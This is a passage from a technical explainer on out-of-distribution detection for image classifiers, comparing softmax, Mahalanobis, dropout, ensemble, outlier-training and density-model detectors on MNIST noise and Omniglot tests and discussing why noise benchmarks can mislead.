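At the threshold that accepts 95% of digits, the detector rejected 73.3% of the Gaussian images. Each rejected image outranks at most 5% of the digits, so together they account for at most 3.7 of the 22.3 points by which the AUROC falls short of 100. At least 18.6 points must therefore come from the 26.7% of images that the detector accepted. Dividing 18.6 by 26.7 gives about 70%, so the detector scored the average accepted noise image as more typical than at least about 70% of the real digits.

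This does not show that the Mahalanobis distance is generally bad at recognising noise. Abdelzad and colleagues computed it from the ten logits, which lack much of the information about the image that is present in the layer before them. On a network trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, their Mahalanobis detector scored 100% on both kinds of noise, while the maximum softmax probability scored 84% on Gaussian noise.

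The plain softmax score could also do much worse than it did on MNIST. On one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, its AUROC on uniform noise was 8%, meaning the network was more confident about the noise than about a real photograph in 92% of comparisons. A high AUROC on noise for an MNIST classifier therefore does not show that the softmax score will work for other classifiers.

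### The early-layer detector

Abdelzad and colleagues' own method scored 100% on noise and on Omniglot. It takes the output of an early layer, here the second convolutional layer, and averages the absolute values within each of the layer's channels:

qₖ = (1 / (w × h)) × sum over all positions of |fᵢⱼₖ|

where w and h are the layer's width and height and fᵢⱼₖ is the value at position (i, j) in channel k. A one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around a single group of examples, then learns which averages are normal for digits. It trains only on digits, although the researchers used FashionMNIST to choose the layer.

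The averaging discards the position of everything in the image. It keeps roughly the amount of each local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Noise contains far more of these patterns than a digit does, so it is easy to recognise this way.

The detector that scored 100% on Omniglot was probably reacting to appearance, such as thinner strokes or a background left white. Some Omniglot characters look like digits, so a detector that relied on shape alone could not have reached 100% unless Abdelzad and colleagues had removed those characters. Sensitivity to appearance was also useful on FashionMNIST, where the same detector scored 99.1%, with an FPR95 of 0.4%. But its Omniglot score is poor evidence that it could recognise a new character written in MNIST's style.

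### Dropout and ensembles

Bayesian methods treat the network's weights as uncertain and measure how much the prediction varies across plausible weights. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with less computation. It runs the same network many times, switching off a random selection of neurons on each run, and averages the probabilities. Abdelzad and colleagues used 100 runs per image. From the same runs, they also computed the mutual information, which is high when individual runs are confident but disagree on the digit.

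Despite the extra computation, Monte Carlo dropout beat the maximum softmax probability by only 0.1 points on Omniglot, and it did slightly worse on both kinds of noise. Mutual information did worse still, with 95.2% on uniform noise compared with 98.1% for a single run. A likely reason is that the 100 runs often agreed on the same wrong digit, since they share most of their weights and a mistake in those weights can affect them all.

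The results differed again for a network trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where mutual information scored 99.9% on Gaussian noise and the maximum softmax probability scored 86.8%. Measuring disagreement can therefore be useful for detecting noise, despite the MNIST results.

An ensemble trains its networks separately, which lets them disagree more. Tiulpin and Blaschko argue that different random starting points do not guarantee enough disagreement. They train the networks one after another and reward each for giving outputs that differ from those of the earlier networks. Their main experiments used ensembles of 11 networks trained on colour images. For one architecture, the method raised the average AUROC over ten OOD sets from 94% to 95% when the training data was CIFAR-10, and from 79% to 88% when it was CIFAR-100.

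These averages cover both noise and photographs, so they do not show how much of the gain came from noise. Scores on noise probably benefited from the training, because Tiulpin and Blaschko measure how much the networks differ on random inputs from a Gaussian distribution with five times the variance of the training data. The networks therefore learn to disagree on a kind of Gaussian noise before they are tested on Gaussian noise. The method never uses the test images, but the noise part of the test is less unfamiliar than it seems.

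### Training with extra outliers

A more direct approach is to show the network OOD images during training and penalise it for being confident about them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) compared several such methods with ordinary training. All used a network with five convolutional layers and took the maximum softmax probability as the detector score.

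The simplest of the methods is Outlier Exposure. For each outlier x, it adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = −(1/10) × [log p₀(x) + log p₁(x) + … + log p₉(x)]

The penalty is smallest when all ten probabilities are 10%. The outliers came from a collection of 50 million small photographs, and the test sets were not used in training.

| Test set | Ordinary training: AUROC | Mean confidence | Outlier Exposure: AUROC | Mean confidence |
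|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.1% | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 77% | 100% | 10% |
| FashionMNIST | 98.0% | 79% | 99.9% | 25% |

The ordinary classifier's AUROC on uniform noise matches the 99% from 2016, so this result has held up across quite different networks.

On uniform noise, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC by less than one point, because the ordinary network already ranked the noise below the digits. But it lowered the mean confidence on noise from 80% to 10%, the lowest value possible with ten classes, while the mean confidence on digits stayed at 99.7%. A user could now read the probability literally, and any threshold between the two means would work for noise. However, the network remained highly confident about handwritten letters.

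Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested adversarial noise. An algorithm started from a uniform noise image and changed each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible. The result still looks like static. For the ordinary network, the AUROC fell from 99.1% to 36.5%, which means the network was usually more confident on the altered noise than on real digits. Random sampling had not produced these images. With Outlier Exposure, the AUROC stayed at 100%.

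An attack can fail because the network is safe or because the algorithm searched badly. To rule out a bad search, Bitterwolf and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the confidence that any altered image could reach. They did this by passing the whole range of allowed values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer. For the network with Outlier Exposure, the limit was 100%, so it gave no guarantee. They then trained networks to keep the limit low. The strictest version had a guaranteed AUROC of 100% on uniform noise, even under the worst alteration within the allowed range. Its accuracy on digits was 98.7%, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary network.

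This is the strongest result on noise among these methods because it covers every image within a stated distance of each test image, not only the test images themselves. It still applies only to images near uniform noise. Earlier work had proved that networks with ReLU units, a common type, can be overconfident far from the training data, so low confidence in one distant region does not imply low confidence in all of them.

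### Variation across seeds and optimisers

Many of these scores come from a single trained network. Training it again with a different seed, the number that determines the random starting point, would have produced slightly different weights and different scores. In 2020, Abdelzad and colleagues measured this variation with a convolutional network like their earlier one. They trained five networks with each of seven optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training.

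For the maximum softmax probability and the widely used optimiser Adam, the means and standard deviations over five seeds were as follows.

| OOD set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 99.3% ± 0.7 | 1.1% ± 1.0 |
| Uniform noise | 98.4% ± 0.8 | 3.4% ± 1.3 |
| Omniglot | 98.2% ± 0.4 | 6.1% ± 1.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 97.3% ± 0.7 | 11.4% ± 3.8 |

Small differences in AUROC matter when the scores are this close to 100%. On FashionMNIST, the AUROC of the five networks, which differed only in their seed, ranged from 96.4% to 98.2%. Their FPR95 ranged from 7.5% to 16.5%, so one network accepted more than twice as many pictures of clothes as another.

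In the table, retraining the network typically moves the softmax score by several times the 0.1-point advantage that Monte Carlo dropout had on Omniglot. Both detectors used the same network, so some of this variation would affect them equally and cancel out, but one network isn't enough to tell how much. The six-point gap between Gaussian noise and Omniglot in 2016, however, is far larger than the variation between seeds here, and it appeared in three training runs.

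The choice of optimiser had a similar effect. For each optimiser, Abdelzad and colleagues averaged results over the four OOD sets, giving more weight to sets with stable results. The average AUROC for the maximum softmax probability ranged from 98.3% with Adam to 99.2% with its variant Nadam. The average FPR95 ranged from 2.4% with Nadam to 4.3% with Adagrad. The classifiers' reported accuracies differed by only 0.15 percentage points, so these differences would have been hard to predict from accuracy on digits.

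The Mahalanobis detector was much less stable. Its AUROC on uniform noise varied widely with the optimiser, and neither it nor the maximum softmax probability was consistently better across two optimisers, Adadelta and Adamax. On FashionMNIST, its average over all optimisers was 69%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. When the researchers swapped the datasets, training on clothes and using digits as the OOD inputs, it scored 98% and the maximum softmax probability scored 66%. They suggest that the MNIST network's logits may not form the Gaussian clusters that the method assumes, and that some optimisers may produce such clusters more readily than others.

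Abdelzad and colleagues ranked detectors by the mean FPR95 multiplied by its standard deviation, so a detector had to be both accurate and consistent to do well. Across 35 networks, ODIN came first on both kinds of noise and on FashionMNIST, while Monte Carlo dropout came first on Omniglot.

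## Why a classifier can be confident on noise

The ordinary digit classifiers in these tests gave uniform noise a mean confidence of roughly 70% to 85%, although such images contain nothing like a digit. Part of the reason is how the networks compute. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind, become almost certain of some class when we multiply nearly any input by a large enough number.

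### Linear pieces

The theorem is about networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs 0 otherwise. For any given image, each unit is therefore either on or off. Among images with the same on/off pattern, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the ten logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row of 784 weights for each digit and a holds ten constants.

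Each pattern has its own V and a, and its own region of input space. A network with three layers of 256 units has 768 switches, so it has at most 2⁷⁶⁸ regions, a huge but finite number. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling do not change this.

Every region is convex, so a straight line between two of its points stays inside it. If we multiply an image x by a growing number α, the input moves along a ray away from the all-black image. Once the ray leaves a region, it cannot return, because the line between the earlier and later points would have to lie inside the region. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit.

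### The theorem

Suppose that in no region does V have two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a scale α > 0 and a class k such that

pₖ(αx) ≥ 1 − ε

and pₖ(αx) tends to 1 as α tends to infinity.

Both restrictions are mild. "Almost every" excludes directions in which two classes tie exactly for the highest rate, and a random image has zero probability of lying in such a direction. Identical rows would mean that the scores for two digits change in the same way with every pixel throughout a region. Hein and colleagues find this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and it would invalidate the result only for rays that end in that region.

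An example with two classes, A and B, shows the mechanism. Suppose a noise image produces a weighted pixel sum of s = 1, so that the image scaled by α produces s = α. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, s) and h₂ = max(0, s − 2)

and its logits are

f_A = 1 + 2h₂ and f_B = 0.5h₁

| Scale α | Logit A | Logit B | Difference | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
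| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 17 | 5 | 12 | 99.9994% |

Up to α = 2, the second unit is off and the confidence falls. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns only the limit. Beyond 2, logit A gains 2 for each further unit of α and logit B gains only 0.5, so the difference keeps growing. If A had a weight of 0.5 on h₂ instead of 2, the rows for A and B would be identical, so both logits would rise at the same rate and the top probability would stay at 50% as α grows.

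A high temperature, as in ODIN, does not remove the problem. Dividing the logits by 1,000 means the difference between them must be 1,000 times as large to give the same probability, but that difference still grows without limit. With only two classes, the temperature does not change which of two inputs gets the higher score.

The effect depends on the architecture. In a radial basis function network, the logits come from the input's similarity to stored training examples, and this similarity fades with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives all classes nearly equal probabilities far from its training data. Researchers have since modified ReLU networks to prevent overconfidence. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) slightly changes the architecture to avoid it in the limit. *Preventing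 Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that provably comes to dominate the others as the input moves away.

### Valid images cannot go that far

The theorem applies only in the limit as inputs grow without bound, but the pixels of a real image lie between 0 and 1. Even a completely white image has a norm only about three times that of a typical digit. The theorem therefore doesn't determine the score of noise clipped to this range.

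Unclipped noise has no such ceiling. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 is N(0, 1) noise scaled by α = 100. According to a warning in the 2016 code, such noise would make the test fail, which is what we would expect of a ReLU network given the theorem.

Hein and colleagues took 10,000 uniform noise images and searched for the smallest scaling factor α ≥ 1 at which the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was only 1.5 for their ordinary MNIST network, compared with 28.1, 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

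Hein and colleagues then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range, and the MNIST network still gave 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. At a scale of 1.5, for example, clipping turns a third of the pixels white and leaves the rest spread evenly between black and white. The image's length rises from about 16 to about 21. The theorem does not cover these clipped images, but a moderate increase in brightness was enough to make the network confident about nearly all of them. The researchers chose the scale separately for each image, so brightening all the noise by one fixed factor might give a lower figure.

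### Smoothed noise and the remedy

The same MNIST network was much less confident on smoothed noise images, half of which started as shuffled digits and half as uniform noise. Its mean confidence was 46%, compared with 99% on real digits, and the AUROC was 99.8%. The network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that by itself reduces overconfidence.

Hein and colleagues propose to train the network for low confidence on noise. Their simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

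loss = (usual loss on digits) + λ × (mean of log top probability on noise)

with λ = 1 and equal numbers of digits and noise images in every batch. It resembles Outlier Exposure, with generated noise in place of photographs. The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), applies the penalty to adversarial noise instead, which a short search produces from each noise image with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

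Each cell gives the mean confidence, followed by the AUROC in brackets.

| Test set | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% (99.8%) | 10.0% (100%) | 10.0% (100%) |
| Adversarial noise | 100% (3.1%) | 10.2% (99.8%) | 16.2% (99.2%) |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 49.2% (99.6%) | 10.5% (100%) | 10.1% (100%) |
| FashionMNIST | 65.4% (97.2%) | 37.3% (99.4%) | 23.9% (99.8%) |
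| Handwritten letters | 82.1% (88.3%) | 78.7% (89.5%) | 75.2% (91.2%) |

The cost in accuracy was small: the error on test digits was 0.51% with ordinary training, 0.74% with CEDA and 0.66% with ACET.

The perfect scores on smoothed noise are weak evidence, because the training noise was generated the same way. Photographs are a better test of whether training on noise lowers confidence on other images that look nothing like digits. The ordinary network's confidence reached 99.6% on one greyscale photograph, while the ACET network's never exceeded 40.4%. Confidence stayed high on letters, whose strokes resemble those of digits, and neither method changed it much.

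A plain noise test also does not show the difference between CEDA and ACET. On CIFAR-10, both scored 100% on smoothed noise, but when an algorithm altered the noise, the AUROC was 3.2% for CEDA and 99.9% for ACET. Even ACET's result depends on how strong the algorithm's search is. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defences of this general kind with better-adapted attacks.

The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. On MNIST, ACET raised the median scale needed for 99.9% confidence from 1.5 to about 3 × 10¹⁵, far beyond the range of any image, but on CIFAR-100 the median stayed at 9.9.

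### Same noise, different training

Kristiadi and colleagues measured how much the score depends on training and on how the noise is generated. They tested a five-layer convolutional network for MNIST on raw uniform noise and smoothed noise. The table includes two more Bayesian methods, variational Bayes and the Laplace approximation.

| Method | Uniform noise: AUROC | Uniform noise: FPR95 | Smoothed noise: FPR95 |
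|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 44.3% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 95.8% | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Laplace approximation | 94.6% | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| Variational Bayes | 90.5% | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All five classifiers labeled 99.4% or 99.5% of the test digits correctly. They would look equally good in a test on smoothed noise, but on uniform noise they ranged from rejecting every input to rejecting almost none. The ordinary network accepted 44% of the uniform noise, while the convolutional network of Abdelzad and colleagues accepted 4% of noise from the same distribution.

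A detector can have both an AUROC of 90.5% and an FPR95 of 93.1% if the noise images all get similar scores. If every noise image had the same score and 90.5% of the digits scored higher, the AUROC would be 90.5%. But the threshold that accepts 95% of digits would lie just below that score, so the detector would accept all the noise. Noise images have such similar overall statistics that their scores probably do cluster in this way. A small change to the network can then move nearly the whole set across the threshold, which makes FPR95 on noise unstable.

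The Bayesian results also show that the theorem's limit may matter little in an actual test. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can correct overconfidence infinitely far from the data, but are not guaranteed to do so for outliers at a moderate distance. Uniform noise is at a moderate distance, and both methods had a higher FPR95 on it than ordinary training did.

### Networks that have learned nothing

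If scale and architecture affect the score, a network might separate noise from ordinary images before any training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested this with photographs. They applied seven common detectors to five copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, each with random weights. They argue that an untrained network has no in-distribution, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of 50%, the same as guessing.

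They compared photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 standard classes, with several kinds of altered or unfamiliar images:

- Heavily blurred photographs scored as OOD, with AUROCs above 50%.
- Photographs with heavy added noise scored as in-distribution, with AUROCs below 50%.
- Photographs of new classes, chosen to look like the originals in style, stayed near 50%.

The same pattern appeared in two other architectures, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, except with one detector on DenseNet-121. Since these networks had learned nothing about photographs, the bias toward noisy images over blurred ones must come from how the architecture and the detector process an image.

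One possible cause is the strength of the input signal. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, so inputs that produce larger activations get more extreme outputs, whether or not the network is trained. Added noise creates sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring removes them.

The check is less damaging for a detector that measures the distance to stored training features. Those features contain information about the training data even if the network itself does not, and random features can still separate blurred images from sharp ones, so a result away from 50% is not necessarily an error. This reasoning does not apply to a score that depends only on the network's output.

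The experiment used noisy photographs rather than digits or pure noise, so it does not show how much of an MNIST classifier's score on uniform noise comes from its architecture. A tester could measure that by scoring an untrained copy of the same network. If the copy also separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 95%, a similar score after training would be poor evidence that the network had learned what digits look like.

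### Density models fail in the other direction

Density models usually do well on noise. Their known weakness is with images that are simpler than the training data.

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that computes exact likelihoods, on the pictures of clothes in FashionMNIST. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixels. A lower value means the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

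| Input | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| FashionMNIST test images | 2.958 |
| MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| Completely black image | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 8.686 |

A detector that rejected unlikely images would easily reject the noise, but it would rate the digits as more normal than the clothes. The difference of 1.125 bits per pixel adds up to 882 bits over 784 pixels, so the model assigns a typical digit about 2⁸⁸² times the likelihood of a typical picture from its own test set, and it assigns a black image an even higher likelihood than the digit.

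The failure occurs in only one direction. A model trained on MNIST assigned lower likelihoods to FashionMNIST, so a digit detector built on such a model would also pass a test on FashionMNIST.

Part of the explanation is variance. For two sets of images with the same mean, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the difference in average log-likelihood as

½ × (curvature of the log-likelihood) × (variance of the new data − variance of the training data)

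in the case of a single pixel. The curvature is negative around a peak. If the new data vary less than the training data, the second bracket is negative too, and the product is positive. House numbers have about the same mean as CIFAR-10 photographs and a smaller variance, so the formula predicts the higher likelihood that the models gave them. For one restricted version of Glow, it does so whatever the values of the model's weights. Greying the images, which reduces their variance, also raised their likelihood, as the formula predicts.

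A second account starts from the difference between the most likely image and a typical one. In unclipped N(0, 1) noise, for example, nearly all images have a length between 26 and 30, but the image with the highest density has every pixel equal to 0. Its density is about e³⁹² times that of a typical draw, yet nobody would ever draw it or anything close to it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose checking whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, so a likelihood can be suspiciously high. Their test detected several of the difficult cases but did poorly when given only a few images. With batches of two, its AUROC for digits against clothes was 14%.

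In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the complexity of the image. They averaged uniform noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step, although none of the images resembled the training photographs.

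They also used the size of a losslessly compressed image file as a measure of complexity. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96. File size alone was therefore almost the same detector as Glow's likelihood.

| OOD set, against CIFAR-10 | Glow likelihood: AUROC | PNG file size: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% |
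| House numbers | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Omniglot | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A test that used only noise would give both PNG and Glow a perfect score as detectors. But PNG is an ordinary image format that was not trained on CIFAR-10, and Glow scored almost every Omniglot character as more normal than the photographs it was trained on.

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's own value:

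S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

where d is the number of pixel values and a higher S means more OOD. A black image now gets no credit for being easy to compress. The AUROC rose to 100% on Omniglot and to 95% on house numbers with FLIF, a more efficient format than PNG. The choice of format can matter a great deal, though. For a Glow model trained on clothes and tested on digits, the AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

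Diffusion models, newer density models that generate images by gradually removing noise, have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects their likelihoods and proposed a similar correction.

For digits, the risk comes from even simpler images, such as an empty box on a form, and possibly from Omniglot characters. A model that Serrà and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave Omniglot characters a higher average likelihood than MNIST digits, probably because their thin strokes leave more of the image black. A density model trained on MNIST could therefore reject all noise and still give Omniglot characters higher likelihoods than digits.

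## What passing and failing these tests proves

In tests by Serrà and colleagues, PNG file size alone perfectly separated noise from CIFAR-10 photographs. Equally crude methods can separate noise from digits. A high score on noise is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned what digits look like, but a low score can still reveal a defect.

### Detecting noise with a single number

Uniform noise images have a mean brightness of about 0.50, with a standard deviation of only 0.29/√784 ≈ 0.01, while digits average about 0.13.

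Suppose a detector rejects every image with a mean brightness above 0.4. This threshold is almost ten standard deviations below the average for noise images, so in practice the detector rejects all of them. It still accepts digits, because each one fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and the equivalent of 314 of those 400 pixels would have to be completely white for the image to reach a mean of 0.4.

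This detector's AUROC on uniform noise is practically 100%, compared with 98.1% for the maximum softmax probability on the convolutional network of Abdelzad and colleagues.

A single pixel is enough to separate MNIST from uniform noise almost perfectly. The top left pixel of an MNIST image is black. In uniform noise with 256 grey levels, that pixel is black in only one image out of 256, so a detector that checks only that pixel has an AUROC of 99.8%. In clipped N(0.5, 1) noise, any given pixel is black 31% of the time, but a detector can check all four corners instead, which are all black in fewer than 1% of images.

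A single negative pixel distinguishes an unclipped N(0, 1) noise image from a digit, since no digit image has one. The probability that all 784 noise pixels are zero or above is 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

Shuffled digits have the same brightness values as real ones, but their neighbouring pixels are unrelated. The average squared difference between neighbours is 2σ² for independent pixels with standard deviation σ, or about 0.19 for shuffled digits. In real digits it is 2σ²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between neighbours. If r is 0.8, this is about 0.04.

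| Test images | Number used | Typical value for digits | Typical value for test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Mean brightness | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian, N(0.5, 1), clipped | Mean brightness | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian, N(0, 1), unclipped | Darkest pixel | 0 | About −3 |
| Shuffled digits | Squared difference between neighbours | 0.04, if r = 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Omniglot, not inverted | Mean brightness | 0.13 | About 0.95 |

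Inverted Omniglot characters are harder to detect by mean brightness. If the strokes cover 5% of the image, its mean brightness is about 0.05, and an image of a thinly drawn 1 can be nearly as dark.

This does not show that trained detectors rely on brightness. A network might reject noise because it finds no strokes in it. But a detector that recognises strokes and one that measures brightness would both score close to 100%, so we cannot tell from the score which kind we have.

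### A pixel model that does well on photographs

The same problem affects tests that use photographs. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) built a deliberately trivial detector for CIFAR-10. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians, a weighted sum of three bell curves, to the pixel values in each colour channel. The model represents which values are common but not how pixels combine into shapes. They scored each image by its likelihood under this model.

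They tested it on five out-of-distribution sets from the paper that introduced ODIN. LSUN and iSUN contain photographs of scenes, and TinyImageNet contains photographs of objects.

| OOD inputs | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN | 99.2% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes, average of ten tests | 11.2% |

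The model did poorly on cropped LSUN, whose images are mostly patches of uniform colour and texture. Ahmed and Courville attribute this to the effect Nalisnick and colleagues described, in which images that vary less than the training data can receive a higher likelihood. Another trivial score, the total strength of the edges in an image, worked better here, with an average precision of about 87.5% when fewer edges counted as more suspicious.

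TinyImageNet also contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. To score 99% on it, a detector must reject many photographs of animals that the classifier learned to recognise. That is correct if OOD means "from a different source", but wrong for a system that should accept any photograph of a cat.

The last row of the table comes from a held-out-class test, in which the detector has to flag inputs from a class left out of training. The pixel model almost completely failed this test, but the drop from 99% to 11% exaggerates the difference.

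### Why the two kinds of figure are not comparable

Average precision is a form of AUPR, so it depends on the proportion of OOD inputs, and random guessing gives a score equal to that proportion. When one of CIFAR-10's ten classes is held out, its images make up 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, so guessing gives 10%. The five other OOD sets are each about as large as the CIFAR-10 test set, so guessing gives about 50%.

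The pixel model scored 11.2% on held-out classes, barely above the 10% expected by chance. Its 58.1% on cropped LSUN was also not far above chance. Its scores on the other four sets were close to perfect.

A trained network's maximum softmax probability had a modest average precision of 34.9% on the held-out classes, well above the pixel model's 11.2% at the same class proportions. The held-out-class test can therefore distinguish a trained classifier from the pixel model, which is a table of common colours. On four of the five other sets, the pixel model scored so close to the maximum that a trained classifier could hardly do better.

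### Traces of resizing

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that resizing had added artificial noise to the LSUN and TinyImageNet images, which a simple measure of smoothness could detect without a neural network. They made corrected versions of both sets.

This fault may have contributed to the pixel model's score of 99.8% on resized LSUN, compared with 58.1% on cropped LSUN. The comparison doesn't isolate the fault's effect, though, because the images also differ in content. A cropped image shows a small part of a room, while a resized one shows the whole room.

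Omniglot could have a similar problem, since testers shrink its drawings by a factor of 3.75. Consider a vertical stroke three pixels wide. Two simple ways of shrinking it leave different traces:

- **Keeping one pixel at regular intervals.** The stroke has a 20% chance of falling between the sampled columns and disappearing. If it survives, it is completely white, without grey edges.
- **Averaging each block of pixels.** The stroke fills at most 3/3.75 of a block's width, so its brightness is at most 80%, except where it meets another stroke.

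MNIST digits usually have both white centres and grey edges. A detector could therefore count grey pixels with the first method and measure the brightest pixel with the second. Either measurement could help it reject Omniglot characters without using their shape.

A tester can check whether the detector is responding to how the images were prepared by using a control set of handwritten digits, scanned at a higher resolution and then inverted and shrunk in the same way as the Omniglot drawings. If the detector rejects these digits about as often as it rejects the Omniglot characters, it is responding mainly to the preparation.

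### Adding a third dataset

Shafaei and colleagues measured how well a detector's success on one out-of-distribution dataset carries over to another. One of their detectors was a network trained to tell in-distribution images from a particular set of outliers. It was nearly perfect on new images from the same two sources. When the outliers came from a third dataset instead, its average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

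The average covers 308 combinations of datasets. The outliers included uniform noise, Gaussian noise, MNIST, FashionMNIST, notMNIST and several sets of photographs.

The 68% is the average of the network's scores on the two groups, weighted equally. Only the outliers had changed, so the network presumably still recognised almost all in-distribution images. If it recognised all of them, it caught only 36% of the new outliers.

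The brightness rule for digits is an extreme example. Its accuracy is 100% on uniform noise but would fall to 50% on inverted Omniglot, because the characters are all dark and the rule accepts every one.

A threshold chosen using one kind of noise can also fail on another, even if the score is reasonable. In the 2016 benchmark, mean confidence was 83% on uniform noise, and a closely related network averaged 99.6% on digits. A tester who knew only these two figures might set the threshold halfway between them, at about 91%. But mean confidence on Gaussian noise was also 91%, so a large share of the Gaussian images would probably score above the threshold.

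Shafaei and colleagues found that the two-dataset test generally overestimated accuracy most for the methods that could adapt most to the outliers. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability has one adjustable number, whereas a network trained on the outliers has millions.

The three-dataset test is less useful when all the outliers are easy to detect. Clothes, photographs and noise still look different from digits when a third dataset is added. With MNIST as the training data, an autoencoder was nearly perfect even in this test. On small images, comparing an input's raw pixels with those of its nearest training images worked about as well as the other methods or better.

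### Tuning on the test's own outliers

A detector can be tuned to a test set without training a new network. The settings for both ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were chosen using images from the same out-of-distribution set on which they were then tested.

The full version of the Mahalanobis detector has more to tune than ODIN. Lee and colleagues computed a distance at several layers of the network and combined the results in a weighted sum:

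S(x) = α₁M₁(x) + α₂M₂(x) + … + α_L M_L(x)

where M_ℓ is the Mahalanobis score at layer ℓ. They chose the weights α with logistic regression, which learned to separate validation images from the two sources. If an early layer happens to react strongly to the contrast of a particular OOD set, it can receive a large weight. This is a small version of the classifier that Shafaei and colleagues trained on outliers.

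Lee and colleagues also tried tuning on adversarial images instead of OOD images. Adversarial images are in-distribution images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. The table, calculated from their results, gives the FPR95 for each kind of tuning and for the maximum softmax probability, which has nothing to tune.

| Training data and network | OOD set | Maximum softmax | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on adversarial | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial |
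|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | House numbers | 67.5% | 13.4% | 59.7% | 3.6% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | House numbers | 79.7% | 37.3% | 87.8% | 8.1% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | House numbers | 59.8% | 13.8% | 29.5% | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | TinyImageNet | 55.3% | 27.5% | 30.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

ODIN lost most of its advantage over the plain softmax score on the first network and became worse than that score on the second. The effect was much smaller in the last two rows, so tuning on OOD data does not always make a result misleading. But a tester who tunes this way cannot know how much of the score depends on the tuning.

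These results seem to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that the choice of tuning set hardly affected ODIN's performance. This may be because they compared one OOD set with another, whereas adversarial images are still recognisable pictures from the training source and may be a poor substitute for house numbers.

Ahmed and Courville avoided the problem by using the same ODIN settings in all their experiments, reasoning that a developer usually has no examples of future anomalies. For digits, a tester could choose the settings using FashionMNIST and report results on noise and Omniglot. Tuning on uniform noise and testing on Gaussian noise would be less convincing because the two are so similar.

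Training on noise before testing on noise raises the same concern, because in experiments by Hein and colleagues, this training lowered confidence far more on noise than on handwritten letters.

A developer may still have good reason to train on noise, such as to stop a form reader from accepting static as digits. The noise score then checks whether that fix worked, like rerunning a failed test after correcting a bug.

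### Equal scores can hide different weaknesses

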